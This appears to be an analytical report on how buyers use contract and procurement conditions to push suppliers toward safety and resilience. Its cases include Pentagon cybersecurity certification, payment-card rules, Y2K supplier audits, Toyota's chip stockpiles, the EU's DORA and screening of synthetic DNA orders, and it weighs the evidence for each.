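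Crew fatigue may be a bigger problem than cost. Grbić and colleagues counted 13 kinds of survey and audit that a tanker undergoes, which together check 1,853 items a year. At least four of these regimes check the same 165 items. Crews have to prepare for each visit and accompany the inspector, and Grbić and colleagues worry that this tires them, which is itself dangerous. They also claim that too many inspections can increase the chance of an accident, citing a 2011 study by Knapp and colleagues. But that study mainly found that inspections reduce losses, and a link between frequent inspections and accidents could also arise because inspectors concentrate on dangerous ships.

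Charterers reply that they can't fully trust a report they did not commission. Seatrade Maritime's *Tanker vetting and issues of trust* considers this understandable, because injured parties increasingly sue the charterer, who has more money than the shipowner. (It cites Total and the *Prestige*, but Total's case concerned the *Erika*.) The article adds that distrust has led to new inspections before, when port states began inspecting ships because they doubted the countries where the ships were registered, and insurers did so because they doubted the classification societies.

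If each inspector has a 30% chance of missing a serious fault, a second, independent inspection cuts the chance that both miss it to 9%. But inspectors who follow the same questionnaire will tend to miss the same things, and repeating an inspection that doesn't cover the inside of the tanks will never find corrosion there. A charterer worried about an old ship would probably do better to pay for a different kind of inspection, such as a structural survey. OCIMF could check whether inspectors are honest and competent by sending a second inspector to a random sample of ships, as the researchers in Gujarat did with polluting plants, without putting every crew through a repeat inspection.

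## Compliance records: cybersecurity rules for suppliers

Oil companies may inspect the same tanker several times a year, but for years the American military rarely checked whether its suppliers followed its cybersecurity rules for protecting sensitive data. It then spent six years building a system of independent checks, and suspended it four months before most of the checks were due to begin.

### A requirement that nobody checked

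According to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) from GAO, Congress's audit office, about 200,000 companies supply the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). Many hold "controlled unclassified information", such as technical drawings, which is not secret but is restricted by the government. A standard contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires them to protect it with the 110 controls in SP 800-171, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The clause also requires suppliers to report cyber incidents, preserve copies of the affected systems and impose the same duties on certain subcontractors, according to Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*.

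The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019) examined how well this worked. From 12,075 contractors with contracts of at least $1m, the auditors picked 26 and assessed nine. They found deficiencies at all nine, including weak passwords, unrepaired vulnerabilities and poor records of security incidents. The auditors didn't choose the contractors at random, so the result can't give a failure rate for the whole industry.

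The other 17 were unsuitable because their contracts had expired, they held no sensitive information, or they kept it on government systems. The purchasing offices also did not always know which contracts involved such information, and they had no process for verifying a supplier's security before or after awarding the work.

Incident reports were a poor substitute because a contractor that doesn't monitor its network will have little to report, even if attackers often get in. Between March 2015 and June 2018, 126 contractors reported 248 incidents.

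### Three levels of checking

The department established the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020, mainly to verify that suppliers had the security controls it already required. CMMC added almost no new controls for most suppliers. After complaints about cost and complexity, the department simplified the programme to three levels, which GAO describes as follows.

| Level | Information the supplier handles | Controls | Who checks |
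|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The supplier, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | An accredited outside firm every three years if the information is defence-related, otherwise the supplier |
| 3 | The most critical controlled information | 134 | The department's own assessors, every three years, after a Level 2 certification |

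Suppliers at every level must also affirm each year that they still comply. The department expected 35% of its suppliers to need an outside assessment at Level 2 and only 2% to qualify for a self-assessment at that level, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025). If the main contract requires an outside assessment, every subcontractor that handles the controlled information needs one too.

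About 70,000 companies (35% of 200,000 suppliers) would need an assessment every three years, which is about 23,000 assessments a year. In December 2025 there were 92 authorised assessment firms and 633 certified assessors. If each assessment took two people, every assessor would have to work on a new one about every five days, including weekends.

GAO found that the department had no documented plan for a shortage. Officials said they could issue waivers, but GAO warned that these would leave the shortage in place and, if common, could defeat the purpose of the programme. The department's buyers were also unprepared. The programme's managers hoped to put about 113,000 purchasing staff through an introductory online course within a year of the start. By September 2025, shortly before the start, 267 had completed it.

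The supplier hires and pays the assessor, as industrial plants in Gujarat did with their pollution auditors before the reforms. Accreditation and a code of conduct may restrain the assessment firms.

### Costs and the suspension

The first phase, which began in November 2025, required only self-assessments. Outside assessments were to become a general requirement on 10 November 2026, with the whole programme in force two years later. On 13 July 2026 the Department of War suspended everything after the first phase. In its announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), the department blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" for driving innovative companies out of defence work. CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* (2026) reports that small suppliers had told Reuters they were reconsidering defence work because of long waits for audits and costs of hundreds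 of thousands of dollars.

The Small Business Administration put the cost for a small firm at $593,800 per certification with an outside assessment, and about $388,600 with a self-assessment, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*. The higher figure works out to about $198,000 a year over three years. At a 10% profit margin, a firm would need about $2m in yearly defence sales to cover that, so a machine shop with $500,000 in yearly defence sales would do better to leave the defence market.

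If the two estimates cover similar firms, the outside check accounts for only about a third of the cost. Much of the rest may be for controls that contracts have required since 2016. A supplier that had already complied would presumably pay much less, so the estimates may be high partly because many suppliers had not. Some suppliers may also protect more than they need to. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports testimony to a House subcommittee on 18 November 2026 that unclear labels lead firms to secure whole sets of documents when only a small part is sensitive. One witness, whose five-person company had been quoted just under $200,000, said the department's reform task force had also concluded that clearer labels could do the most to reduce the number of firms that bear these costs.

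The exits could help the department by reducing the number of companies from which sensitive drawings can be stolen, but they could also deprive it of the only local firm that can heat-treat a part.

The suspension was still in force at the time of that hearing. An instruction of 3 September had required contracting officers to remove outside assessments from existing and new contracts. The task force has since outlined several short- and medium-term steps to address the programme's problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Until the department acts on them, it relies on self-assessments and a few government-led assessments, which is close to the arrangement the inspector general criticised in 2019.

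Some large contractors are still asking for certificates. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a summer 2026 survey by Redspin, which sells assessments. Only 23.3% of main contractors said they were relaxing the requirement for their subcontractors, and 39.5% were undecided. About 78% of all respondents said they were still working towards certification or already had it. Redspin benefits from the impression that firms still want certification, and those that answer its surveys are probably keener on it than most. Still, the survey suggests that requirements main contractors place on subcontractors can outlast government enforcement for a while, since a main contractor may fear that the rule will return.

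Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, defended the review by saying that compliance is only a "point in time check" and "doesn't equal security". That is true, but it applies at least as much to a self-assessment. Her other criticism, that CMMC did not address how to make a manufacturing line resilient to cyberattack, is more relevant to preparedness. The programme mostly protects the confidentiality of documents. A supplier could keep every drawing safe and still be unable to produce anything for a month after an attack on its machines.

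### Liability for lying

A false self-assessment can cost a supplier a lot of money even if the buyer never cancels an order. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly bills the government while breaking an important contract term can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. Employees who expose the fraud can receive a share of the money recovered, which gives them an incentive to inform the government about their employers.

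On 3 November 2026 the Justice Department announced a $13m settlement with two related companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026). The government alleged that between 2018 and 2024 they had billed for work while knowing they lacked required controls, had no up-to-date security plans for much of that time and had submitted inaccurate assessments. It did not allege that anyone had stolen data.

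Such a penalty can come before any disaster, and it can be large enough to make certification worthwhile. A firm that expected to pay $13m if caught would do better to spend $593,800 on certification if its chance of being caught were above about 5%. (ILC's own compliance costs may have been higher, and a small supplier's penalty would be lower.) However, the alleged conduct went on for more than six years. The Act also does little about a supplier that honestly but wrongly believes its controls work, a mistake that an outside assessor could find.

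### Payment cards: a rule without a government

The payment-card industry has enforced a security standard for about two decades without waiting for a law. Visa, Mastercard and three other card companies founded a council in 2006 to maintain the standard, PCI DSS, which covers any business that stores, processes or transmits card data. The card companies themselves enforce it through the banks that handle merchants' card payments. The largest merchants undergo a yearly assessment, while most small ones fill in a self-assessment questionnaire.

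The merchant is the customer in this arrangement, since it buys payment services from the bank, but the mechanism otherwise resembles a procurement lever. Losing the ability to accept cards is an unusually strong threat because few shops can survive without it. The card companies fine the bank, which usually passes the fine on to the merchant. Commonly quoted fines run from $5,000 to $100,000 a month, but these figures are hard to confirm because the contracts are private. Banks also have their own money at stake because they pay for fraud and replacement cards.

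Even so, many firms don't stay compliant. Verizon's *2020 Payment Security Report* found that only 27.9% of the organisations it assessed had maintained full compliance in 2019. Most of the others had passed before but let some controls lapse between assessments.

In 2009 Visa said that no breached company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach. If about 28% of firms were compliant and compliance made no difference, about 28 of every 100 breached firms should be compliant. Finding none therefore seems, at first, to show that the standard works extremely well.

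But investigators already know how the attackers got in when they decide whether a breached firm complied. The standard has hundreds of detailed requirements, and the gap the attackers used will often violate one of them. Heartland, a payment processor, passed its assessment in 2008, suffered a huge theft of card data the same year, and lost its place on Visa's list of compliant companies in 2009. Reclassifying firms after a breach almost guarantees that no breached firm counts as compliant. A fair test would use each firm's status as recorded before any breach.

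### Cyber Essentials and the 92% figure

The British government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 to protect organisations against common attacks. It requires five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on user access, protection against malware, and prompt software updates. For the basic certificate, an organisation completes a self-assessment, which a certification body reviews. Cyber Essentials Plus adds a technical test. Central government has required a certificate since October 2014 for contracts that involve certain personal data or IT services. The government's *Cyber Essentials scheme process evaluation* reports that monthly certificates grew from fewer than 500 in January 2017 to almost 3,500 in January 2023.

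Supporters of Cyber Essentials often say that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make an insurance claim. In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a speech for the scheme's tenth anniversary, a UK government minister attributed the figure to "recent insurance data" and said the government could "now prove" the scheme works. *Cyber Essentials FAQs*, from the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), repeats the figure. Neither source names the dataset, gives the number of policies or claims alongside the figure, or describes the uncertified firms in the comparison, so outsiders can't check it.

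The centre's 2023 annual review gave an earlier figure of 80% for the reduction, according to CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials Impact Evaluation report* (2024). If both figures measure the same thing, certified firms' claim rate fell from one fifth of other firms' rate to less than a tenth in about a year. The five controls can hardly have improved that quickly, so it is more likely that the figures rest on a small number of claims or that the comparison changed.

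A selection effect is very likely, because few organisations take part and those that volunteer for a security certificate probably care more about security than the rest. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations, or about 0.6%, held a certificate in February 2024.

Carefulness alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large, however. If the certificate had no effect, the average uncertified firm would need to have 12.5 times the claim rate of the certified ones. The two groups' insurance may also differ. According to CyberSmart's *Insurance Cover*, British organisations with a turnover below £20m can get £25,000 of cyber cover free if they certify the whole organisation. Firms that receive a small free policy may forget they have it, while firms that bought one may have done so because they felt exposed.

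Certified firms could have a claim rate about 92% lower than other firms even if the certificate prevented nothing. Suppose they have a third as many incidents because they were always more careful, and are only a quarter as likely to claim for each one. Their claim rate would then be one twelfth that of other firms. This is only a possibility, because nobody outside the scheme can say whether the data include the free policies.

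The controls probably reduce claims, because prompt updates and malware protection block many routine attacks, but the 92% figure can't show by how much. The surveys in the government's evaluation don't settle this either. For example, 80% of respondents agreed that certification can reduce the cost of a common attack, but this was the opinion of people who had chosen to certify.

The government could get better evidence from its own contracts, because some suppliers certify only when a new contract requires it. If these suppliers' claims fell by more than those of similar suppliers whose contracts did not change, certification would be a much more convincing explanation for the difference.

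### Asking software makers to do better

Some buyers have tried less formal pressure. In April 2025 JPMorganChase's chief information security officer, Patrick Opet, published an open letter to the bank's suppliers. He warned that dependence on a few online software providers could let one failure spread through the whole economy. He asked suppliers to prioritize security at least as highly as new products, and to offer continuous evidence that their controls work instead of relying on yearly compliance checks. Security incidents had already forced the bank to isolate some suppliers.

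The letter concerns harm well beyond one bank, which is unusual for a request from a private buyer. But it set no deadline or minimum standard and did not specify which suppliers would lose business. Security companies publicly welcomed it, some while advertising products that fitted its demands. Public praise takes little effort, so it is weak evidence that any supplier changed its software. The bank may be making firmer demands in its private contracts, which would matter more than the letter.

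In 2022 the White House budget office told agencies to obtain a signed statement from software makers that they followed secure development practices. A common form followed in March 2024. President Biden ordered a system for verifying the statements in January 2025, just before he left office, and President Trump cancelled it in June. In January 2026 the budget office withdrew the general requirement, arguing that it had put compliance ahead of real security. Each agency now decides for itself whether to ask for the form. A software company can therefore face different demands from different agencies, and the government has lost some of the leverage it had as a single large buyer.

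### Lessons for buying AI

*Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats the cybersecurity rules as a model for government purchases of AI. It recommends sorting AI systems by risk and reserving costly audits for the riskier ones. Outside auditors would help assess suppliers, but the government would make the final decision and run a centre of expertise to oversee them. The paper also recommends training for purchasing staff and contract terms that can compel suppliers to report AI incidents.

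The recommendations fit the Pentagon's difficulties well, especially the one on training. But CSET's case for procurement relies on the wide adoption of cybersecurity frameworks, and the inspector general's audit shows that practice can fall far short of adoption on paper. CMMC already matched the level of checking to the sensitivity of the information, but it still ran into trouble because the middle category contained about 70,000 companies and too few people could assess them.

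That problem should be smaller for the most capable AI systems, because there are only a handful of frontier AI developers and they can afford audits that a machine shop could not. Deciding what the auditors should check may be harder. The Pentagon could start from 110 fairly concrete controls, such as whether an account locks after repeated failed logins. There is no equally settled list of requirements for checking whether a powerful AI system is safe.

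## Case histories: asking suppliers to prepare for disasters

The Pentagon's cybersecurity rules do little to keep a supplier working after an attack. Some buyers have asked their suppliers to prepare for that kind of interruption. The largest such effort was for a disaster whose date everyone knew years in advance.

### The year-2000 computer fault

Many older computer systems stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. The U.S. Congress's *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (1998) states that "at least thousands but possibly millions" of systems, programs and chips were faulty. A carmaker could repair all its own computers and still have to stop production because a supplier's machines had failed.

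Chrysler, Ford and General Motors shared many suppliers and did not want to send each one three Y2K surveys, so they asked a trade association, the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), to run a single survey. *Automakers get a jump start on Y2K compliance with trade group* (Weil, 1998) reports that it went to 125,000 sites worldwide from September 1997. It covered factory machines, security systems, lifts, and the supplier's own trading partners and banks. Suppliers objected to the first version, which had more than 200 questions, and AIAG cut it to 24. Volvo and Toyota's North American arm joined the group, and several German and French carmakers paid to use the survey.

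Many suppliers did not answer. A manager at Budd, itself a large supplier to the carmakers, told WardsAuto in 1998 that no more than 20% of its 500 primary suppliers had responded. Ford's manager for supplier readiness said he had not met a supplier that denied the problem, but the firms that had done nothing were probably the least likely to reply.

The carmakers and their larger suppliers therefore began random audits. GM's head of purchasing said that when his staff set the date forward to 2000 at some sites, security gates would not open and robots stopped working. In Ford's own test at an engine plant in Windsor, Ontario, the chip on every pallet signalled that the pallet needed repair. These tests were much better evidence than a questionnaire. Preparedness for most other disasters, such as earthquakes, cannot be tested as directly, because a factory cannot reproduce the conditions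 by changing a date.

The threat to suppliers was mostly implicit. A GM manager warned those still outside the AIAG programme that their risks would rise sharply after the first quarter of 1999, according to WardsAuto's *Suppliers unite for a stronger voice*. Ford said it wanted to help suppliers, not choose which ones to drop, but added that they knew their future business depended on being ready. Dropping a supplier a few months before the deadline could itself have stopped the assembly line. Chrysler instead planned to estimate how many extra parts a high-risk supplier should make in advance to keep production going if its machines failed.

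A Chrysler executive pointed out that a third-tier fastener maker could close a car plant as easily as the largest direct supplier could. In August 1998 the carmakers began to extend the assessment to lower tiers through their direct suppliers, according to The Auto Channel's *AIAG Year 2000 Task Force Cascades Common Assessment Program* (1998). This was a flow-down requirement, introduced less than 17 months before the deadline.

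### Making it safer to admit a fault

A supplier that said it was ready for the year 2000 could be sued if it turned out to be wrong, so saying nothing was safer. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem heard from several industries that fear of lawsuits was stopping companies from sharing information that would have helped others make repairs.

The Act of October 1998 reduced the risk in two ways. First, if a company labelled a written statement a "year 2000 readiness disclosure", an opponent in a private lawsuit generally could not use it as evidence that it was true. Second, a company was no longer liable for an honest or careless misstatement about its readiness. The other side had to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the statement was material and that the company had known it was false, meant to deceive, or been reckless about its accuracy. The Act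 did not change most existing contract rights, so a buyer could still sue over parts that never arrived.

It also exempted companies from competition law, until July 2001, when they cooperated to prevent or correct year-2000 failures. The exemption did not cover agreements to boycott anyone. Carmakers could therefore tell one another which suppliers were behind, but could not rely on the exemption if they agreed to stop buying from those suppliers. European law today makes a similar distinction for buyers that share a supplier database.

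This approach suits dangers that suppliers are embarrassed to admit, including near misses, but it gives buyers weaker protection against sloppy assurances. The Act came more than a year after the carmakers sent out their first questionnaires, so it can't be why they started.

### Why a quiet New Year proves little

Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) counts hundreds of reported faults, such as late Medicare payments and double billing by some credit card companies, but no serious disruption. The United States had spent an estimated $100bn on preparations. The committee thought the money well spent and named attention to suppliers as one reason there was so little disruption. The Auto Channel's *AIAG's Year 2000 Program Yields Long-Term Benefits* (2000) reports that AIAG also said its programme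 had helped the industry avoid a disruption of production, though AIAG had an interest in presenting its own programme as a success.

The main reason for doubt is that places that prepared much less were also fine. In early 1999, half of America's small and medium-sized businesses had not yet addressed the problem, according to the committee's earlier report, *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. Many countries started very late, and the committee found the calm abroad "somewhat surprising".

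Experts had also overestimated one of the main dangers. In late 1998 and early 1999 they projected that 2–3% of the chips built into machines would fail, but by the end of 1999 test results pointed to 0.001%. At that lower rate, 100 factories with 1,000 such chips each would have had one failure in total, rather than 2,000 to 3,000.

The committee offered several explanations that would give the preparations more credit. Countries that started late could copy repairs and tools developed elsewhere. Many set their computers' clocks back as a temporary fix. Utilities and companies put extra staff on standby or switched to manual operation so they could deal with faults quickly. The committee also thought it had underestimated how much multinational companies influenced the countries where they operated. If so, pressure from large buyers and employers helps explain the calm abroad, though the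 report does not measure that influence.

The records are too poor to settle the question. Companies had no reason to report faults they had already repaired, and 32 countries reported no incidents to the official international centre even though reliable news services had described incidents there. Slate wrote in 2009 that no government, private or academic body had since examined the bug. Computerworld's *Congress* (2000) reports that a House subcommittee concluded federal spending was justified, partly because companies had spent heavily too. That is a weak argument, since companies may also overspend when they fear lawsuits or blame.

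Because their tests found machines that failed, the carmakers probably prevented some stoppages, though nobody knows how many. Suppliers also had a strong reason to act, since the same fault would have stopped their own factories. A buyer that asks suppliers to protect strangers from harm can't count on that self-interest.

The carmakers were mainly protecting their own supply of parts, but their suppliers' repairs also helped every other customer. Stockpiling is different because if buyers all do it at once, they can cause the shortage they fear. The committee praised Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, for reassuring assessments that it believed had discouraged stockpiling.

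### Toyota's chips

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck Japan and cut off many of Toyota's suppliers. The company estimated that the disaster might affect its supply of more than 1,200 parts and materials. Its production took about four months to return to normal in Japan and six months elsewhere. Shirouzu's *How Toyota thrives when the chips are down* describes what the company did next, based on four unnamed sources at Toyota and in the chip business.

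Toyota made a list of 500 priority items, including chips, and then required suppliers to hold two to six months' worth of chips for it, depending on how long a new order took to arrive. This was a sharp change for the company that had pioneered just-in-time production, in which parts arrive shortly before the factory needs them. Parts makers, chip makers and traders hold the stock, and Toyota helps pay for it by returning some of the price cuts it demands from suppliers every year.

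Toyota also mapped its supply chain. Fortune (2021) describes a database called Rescue, with thousands of entries covering Toyota's suppliers and their suppliers. Toyota's purchasing chief said the database had cut the time needed to find the source of a problem from two weeks to 12 hours. A company that finds a chip shortage two weeks before its rivals may be able to buy the remaining stock, although mapping doesn't increase the total supply.

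The arrangements passed their first big test, a worldwide chip shortage. By March 2021 the shortage had forced Volkswagen, GM, Ford, Honda and Stellantis to slow or suspend some production, while Toyota had raised its planned output for the year. In August, however, Toyota announced that it would suspend work at 14 Japanese plants for various periods and cut its September production plan by 40%, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Toyota Cuts Shows Covid Ravaging Even Best Supply Planners* (2021).

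Four months' worth of chips lasts four months if deliveries stop completely and ten months if they fall by 40%, because the stock then has to replace only the missing 40%. Harman, which supplies audio and display systems to Toyota, was already short of some chips in November 2020, ten months before the September 2021 cuts. Toyota's stocks therefore seem to have lasted about as long as one would expect, though the true shortfall is unknown and other parts were scarce too.

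The stocks may not be the only reason Toyota fared better than other carmakers. Toyota had designed and made some of its own chips for three decades. It also has financial stakes in its suppliers, and an analyst quoted by Supply Chain Dive thought this set it apart from most or all other carmakers. A company that copied the contract clause might not get the same cooperation from its suppliers.

Some of the methods Toyota used to protect itself also helped other buyers. If a supplier builds up a stock while chips are plentiful, Toyota can use that stock in a crisis and leave more of the new chips for everyone else. But Harman's agreement also obliged it to put Toyota ahead of other customers and keep Toyota supplied for four months or more. In a shortage, that priority gives Toyota chips that would have gone to other carmakers, without increasing the total supply.

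### Pandemics and masks

Between 2005 and 2007, many governments worried that H5N1 bird flu might begin to spread easily between people. In December 2005, the US health department published a voluntary planning checklist for businesses, which suggested that they identify the suppliers and materials they would need in a pandemic. A company could complete that item without asking its suppliers to do anything.

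The plans faced a harder test in 2020. Nearly 75% of multinational firms reported supply-chain disruptions linked to failures of health systems or to policy constraints, according to *The Next Crisis Won't Wait*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks. The figure doesn't separate prepared firms from unprepared ones, so it provides little evidence about whether planning helped.

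American hospitals had a clear reason to want secure supplies of masks, but they failed to keep domestic makers in business. During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, Prestige Ameritech, a mask maker in Texas, hired workers and expanded production. When the emergency ended, hospitals went back to cheaper imports, and the company almost went bankrupt. The same thing happened on a larger scale after COVID-19. Many of the American firms that started making masks in 2020 had cut jobs or closed production lines within a couple of years as cheap imports returned.

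The hospitals' choice may have made financial sense. NTI quotes a forecast by the consultancy Airfinity of a 28% chance of a COVID-like pandemic by 2033, which works out at roughly 3–5% a year, depending on the starting date. Suppose a hospital saves $50,000 a year by importing its masks, and the yearly chance of a pandemic is 4%. Buying domestic masks is then worthwhile only if it would save the hospital more than $1.25m in a pandemic. A hospital with a tight budget may doubt that, especially since it could hope to buy from the domestic maker in an emergency without having been a customer before, but no domestic maker will survive if every hospital reasons this way.

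A priority clause like Toyota's with Harman would give loyal customers some reward, but it would leave other hospitals with fewer masks, and an infection that spreads in one hospital can reach patients in another. That spillover is a reason for government to pay. A 2021 law generally requires three federal departments to sign contracts of at least two years for American-made protective equipment, and in 2023 Medicare began compensating hospitals for the extra cost of certain domestic respirators. Long contracts matter because mask makers also need orders in the years between outbreaks.

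NTI's article, part of a series called "Risky Business", reports on a January 2026 panel of industry leaders and makes a business case for preparedness. Companies have manufacturing capacity, digital monitoring and knowledge of supply chains, and NTI wants them to make arrangements with governments before the next pandemic. NTI also encourages them to use its Global Health Security Index, which rates countries' preparedness, to see where they are exposed. Only 11% of countries have plans for delivering medical countermeasures, which NTI presents as an opening for logistics companies. The article's clearest example of prevention is a DNA manufacturer that screens its orders. The article proposes no conditions for buyers to set for their suppliers.

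NTI's *The Private Sector's Role in Advancing Global Health Security* adds that the index covers 195 countries and includes an indicator for laboratory supplies. National scores like these are a crude guide to an individual supplier, since a well-run factory can operate in a badly prepared country. They can also encourage a buyer to move its orders out of a country with weak hospitals. This makes the buyer's own supply safer, but the hospitals stay weak and an outbreak there can still spread. A buyer that wanted to reduce pandemic risk would do better to keep its orders there and pay for disease surveillance around its suppliers' factories.

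### When the law makes buyers ask

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and insurers to have a tested exit plan for each technology supplier that supports a critical function. The contract must oblige the supplier to keep serving them during a transition period. The Act also requires audit rights and contingency plans, which are supposed to make leaving a supplier a last resort. Larger firms must run a simulated attack on their live systems at least every three years. Suppliers must take part if the test covers their services, and several financial firms can share one test.

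The Act also makes each firm keep a register of its technology contracts. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities combined these registers to see which suppliers the industry relied on, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). In effect, they made a map like Toyota's for a whole industry. On 18 November 2025 they named 19 providers as critical. The list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, data-centre operators and telecommunications companies, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) gives the four criteria the authorities used: how much damage a failure would do, how important the provider's customers are, how far those customers rely on the provider for critical functions, and how hard the provider would be to replace.

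No single bank could have produced this list, which matters for exit plans because different banks' plans can conflict. Suppose ten banks use the same cloud provider and each has a sensible plan to move to the same competitor, which has room for only two of them. An auditor who saw only one plan could approve it, yet at least eight would fail if the provider collapsed. Noticing the conflict requires seeing all ten plans.

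An overseer can now demand information from the critical providers, inspect their premises and make recommendations. It can fine a provider that refuses to cooperate 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of refusal, for up to six months. For a company with yearly sales of €100bn, that is about €2.7m a day and at most about €500m. If a provider ignores a recommendation, national regulators can ultimately order banks to stop using it. Since the authorities chose these 19 companies partly because they are hard to replace, such an order might hurt the banks more than the provider.

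Publishing a list of critical providers is an early step, and it doesn't show that banks now cope better with an outage. Recovery times before and after January 2025 and the results of realistic exit tests would be better evidence. In principle, the Act goes further than Toyota did. It is meant to keep the financial system working, so it makes each bank ask for safeguards that partly benefit other banks and their customers. A hospital that uses the same cloud may benefit if the provider becomes more reliable, but the Act doesn't give the hospital an exit plan.

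### Disasters that outlast the stock

Most of these measures rely on help arriving, or deliveries resuming, within a few months, but a very large volcanic eruption or a nuclear war could reduce harvests around the world for several years. A six-month stock of food would cover a 50% shortfall for one year. If the whole world were short of food, a priority clause would affect only who went hungry. Buyers could increase the total food supply by paying suppliers to hold larger stocks in good years, or to prepare factories that can turn other raw materials into food.

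A blackout lasting months would expose a different weakness, because suppliers' emergency plans often depend on one another. A telephone company may rely on diesel generators while its fuel supplier relies on electric pumps and telephones. Before 2000, telecommunications companies assessed the readiness of power companies, banks assessed the telecommunications companies, and power companies assessed both of the others. A buyer worried about a long blackout could revive that practice and ask its most important suppliers to run a joint drill with no mains power or fuel deliveries for several days.

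## Purchasing rules for synthetic DNA

The American government uses a purchasing condition to try to prevent a pandemic started by a virus made from synthetic DNA. Under a policy that takes full effect in October 2027, laboratories that receive federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that check what they are selling and to whom.

### What gene-synthesis companies sell

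A customer sends a gene-synthesis company a text file containing a genetic sequence, and the company makes the DNA. Products range from short strands (oligonucleotides) to whole genes. Laboratories can also buy a benchtop synthesiser and make DNA on site. Most purchases come from drug companies, universities and firms that do research or manufacturing for others, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026).

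The same service could help someone make a dangerous virus without obtaining a sample of it. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces this worry to 2002, when scientists in New York made infectious poliovirus from synthetic material. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* bought a short piece of the smallpox genome, made as harmless as possible with scientists' help. The newspaper found that many suppliers did not screen every order.

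Suppliers that screen orders use software to compare each one with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and they also check who the customer is. If the software finds a match, an expert reviews it and may ask about the customer's institution and plans. The supplier then fills the order, refuses it or reports it to the authorities. Suppliers can't refuse every match, because vaccine researchers need pieces of dangerous viruses.

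Expert time for screening is expensive, and it has become a larger share of the cost of an order as DNA has become cheaper. Gammack, an executive at a DNA supplier, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening also delays some orders and occasionally means turning down a sale. For example, if a supplier charges $100 for an order and spends $4 on screening and $86 on everything else, it makes $10. A competitor that doesn't screen can charge $97 and make $11. The customer gets the same DNA from either company, and nearly all the harm from a pandemic would fall on other people, so the customer has little financial reason to prefer the supplier that screens.

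Competition has not always lowered standards, however. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed replacing expert review with an automatic check against a preselected, continually updated list, which would have been faster and cheaper but less thorough. Critics objected that many firms already did better, and the two companies dropped the plan within months. The reversal was easier in a small industry, where companies could see what their rivals were doing and a scandal at one would have hurt them all.

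### The industry's own rules

In November 2009, GeneArt, DNA2.0 and three other companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). Under a common protocol, its members compare every order with a shared database of regulated pathogens and at least one public database, have an expert review any match, and keep records for at least eight years. They also refuse to sell DNA from regulated pathogens to resellers that won't identify the final users, which works much like a flow-down clause. The protocol is voluntary, and Gammack calls the system "largely an honor system".

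Buyers who want to cite a published standard can use ISO 20688-2, which dates from 2024. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first globally negotiated technical standard with requirements for screening DNA orders. The standard also covers production and quality control, so although no country has to adopt it, a buyer could cite it in a contract to cover both quality and screening.

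The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), launched in 2024 and based in Geneva, tries to make screening cheaper by giving away open-source software called the Common Mechanism. A small supplier that uses it doesn't have to buy screening software but still has to pay an expert to review the matches.

IBBIS also maps the world's DNA suppliers. It knows of more than 700, but outsiders can identify a screening system at only 69, or about 10%. The share of DNA that goes unscreened may be lower than 90%, because some suppliers may screen without saying so, and Mehta and Hopkins report that major suppliers commonly screened by 2024, while smaller ones were inconsistent. But a malicious customer needs only one careless supplier, so small firms matter out of proportion to their sales.

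### The 2024 framework

In 2006, a federal advisory board recommended requiring federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen orders. The government instead published voluntary guidance in 2010. A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute found that most suppliers followed the guidance, but argued that a purchasing requirement would give them a stronger incentive because federal grantees and contractors made up a very large share of American customers.

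President Biden ordered such a condition in October 2023, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the details in its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). From 26 April 2025, recipients of federal research money were to buy only from suppliers that attested to screening. Buyers only had to look for a statement on the supplier's website or ask for one, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Customers* (2025). Suppliers didn't have to provide much proof either. Molecular Assemblies' *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework*, for example, is a single paragraph.

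The government had planned to develop technical specifications and stress tests for screening, but neither was ready when President Trump cancelled Biden's order in January 2025. The framework therefore depended on self-declared compliance, as the Pentagon's cybersecurity rules did before the Pentagon introduced outside assessments.

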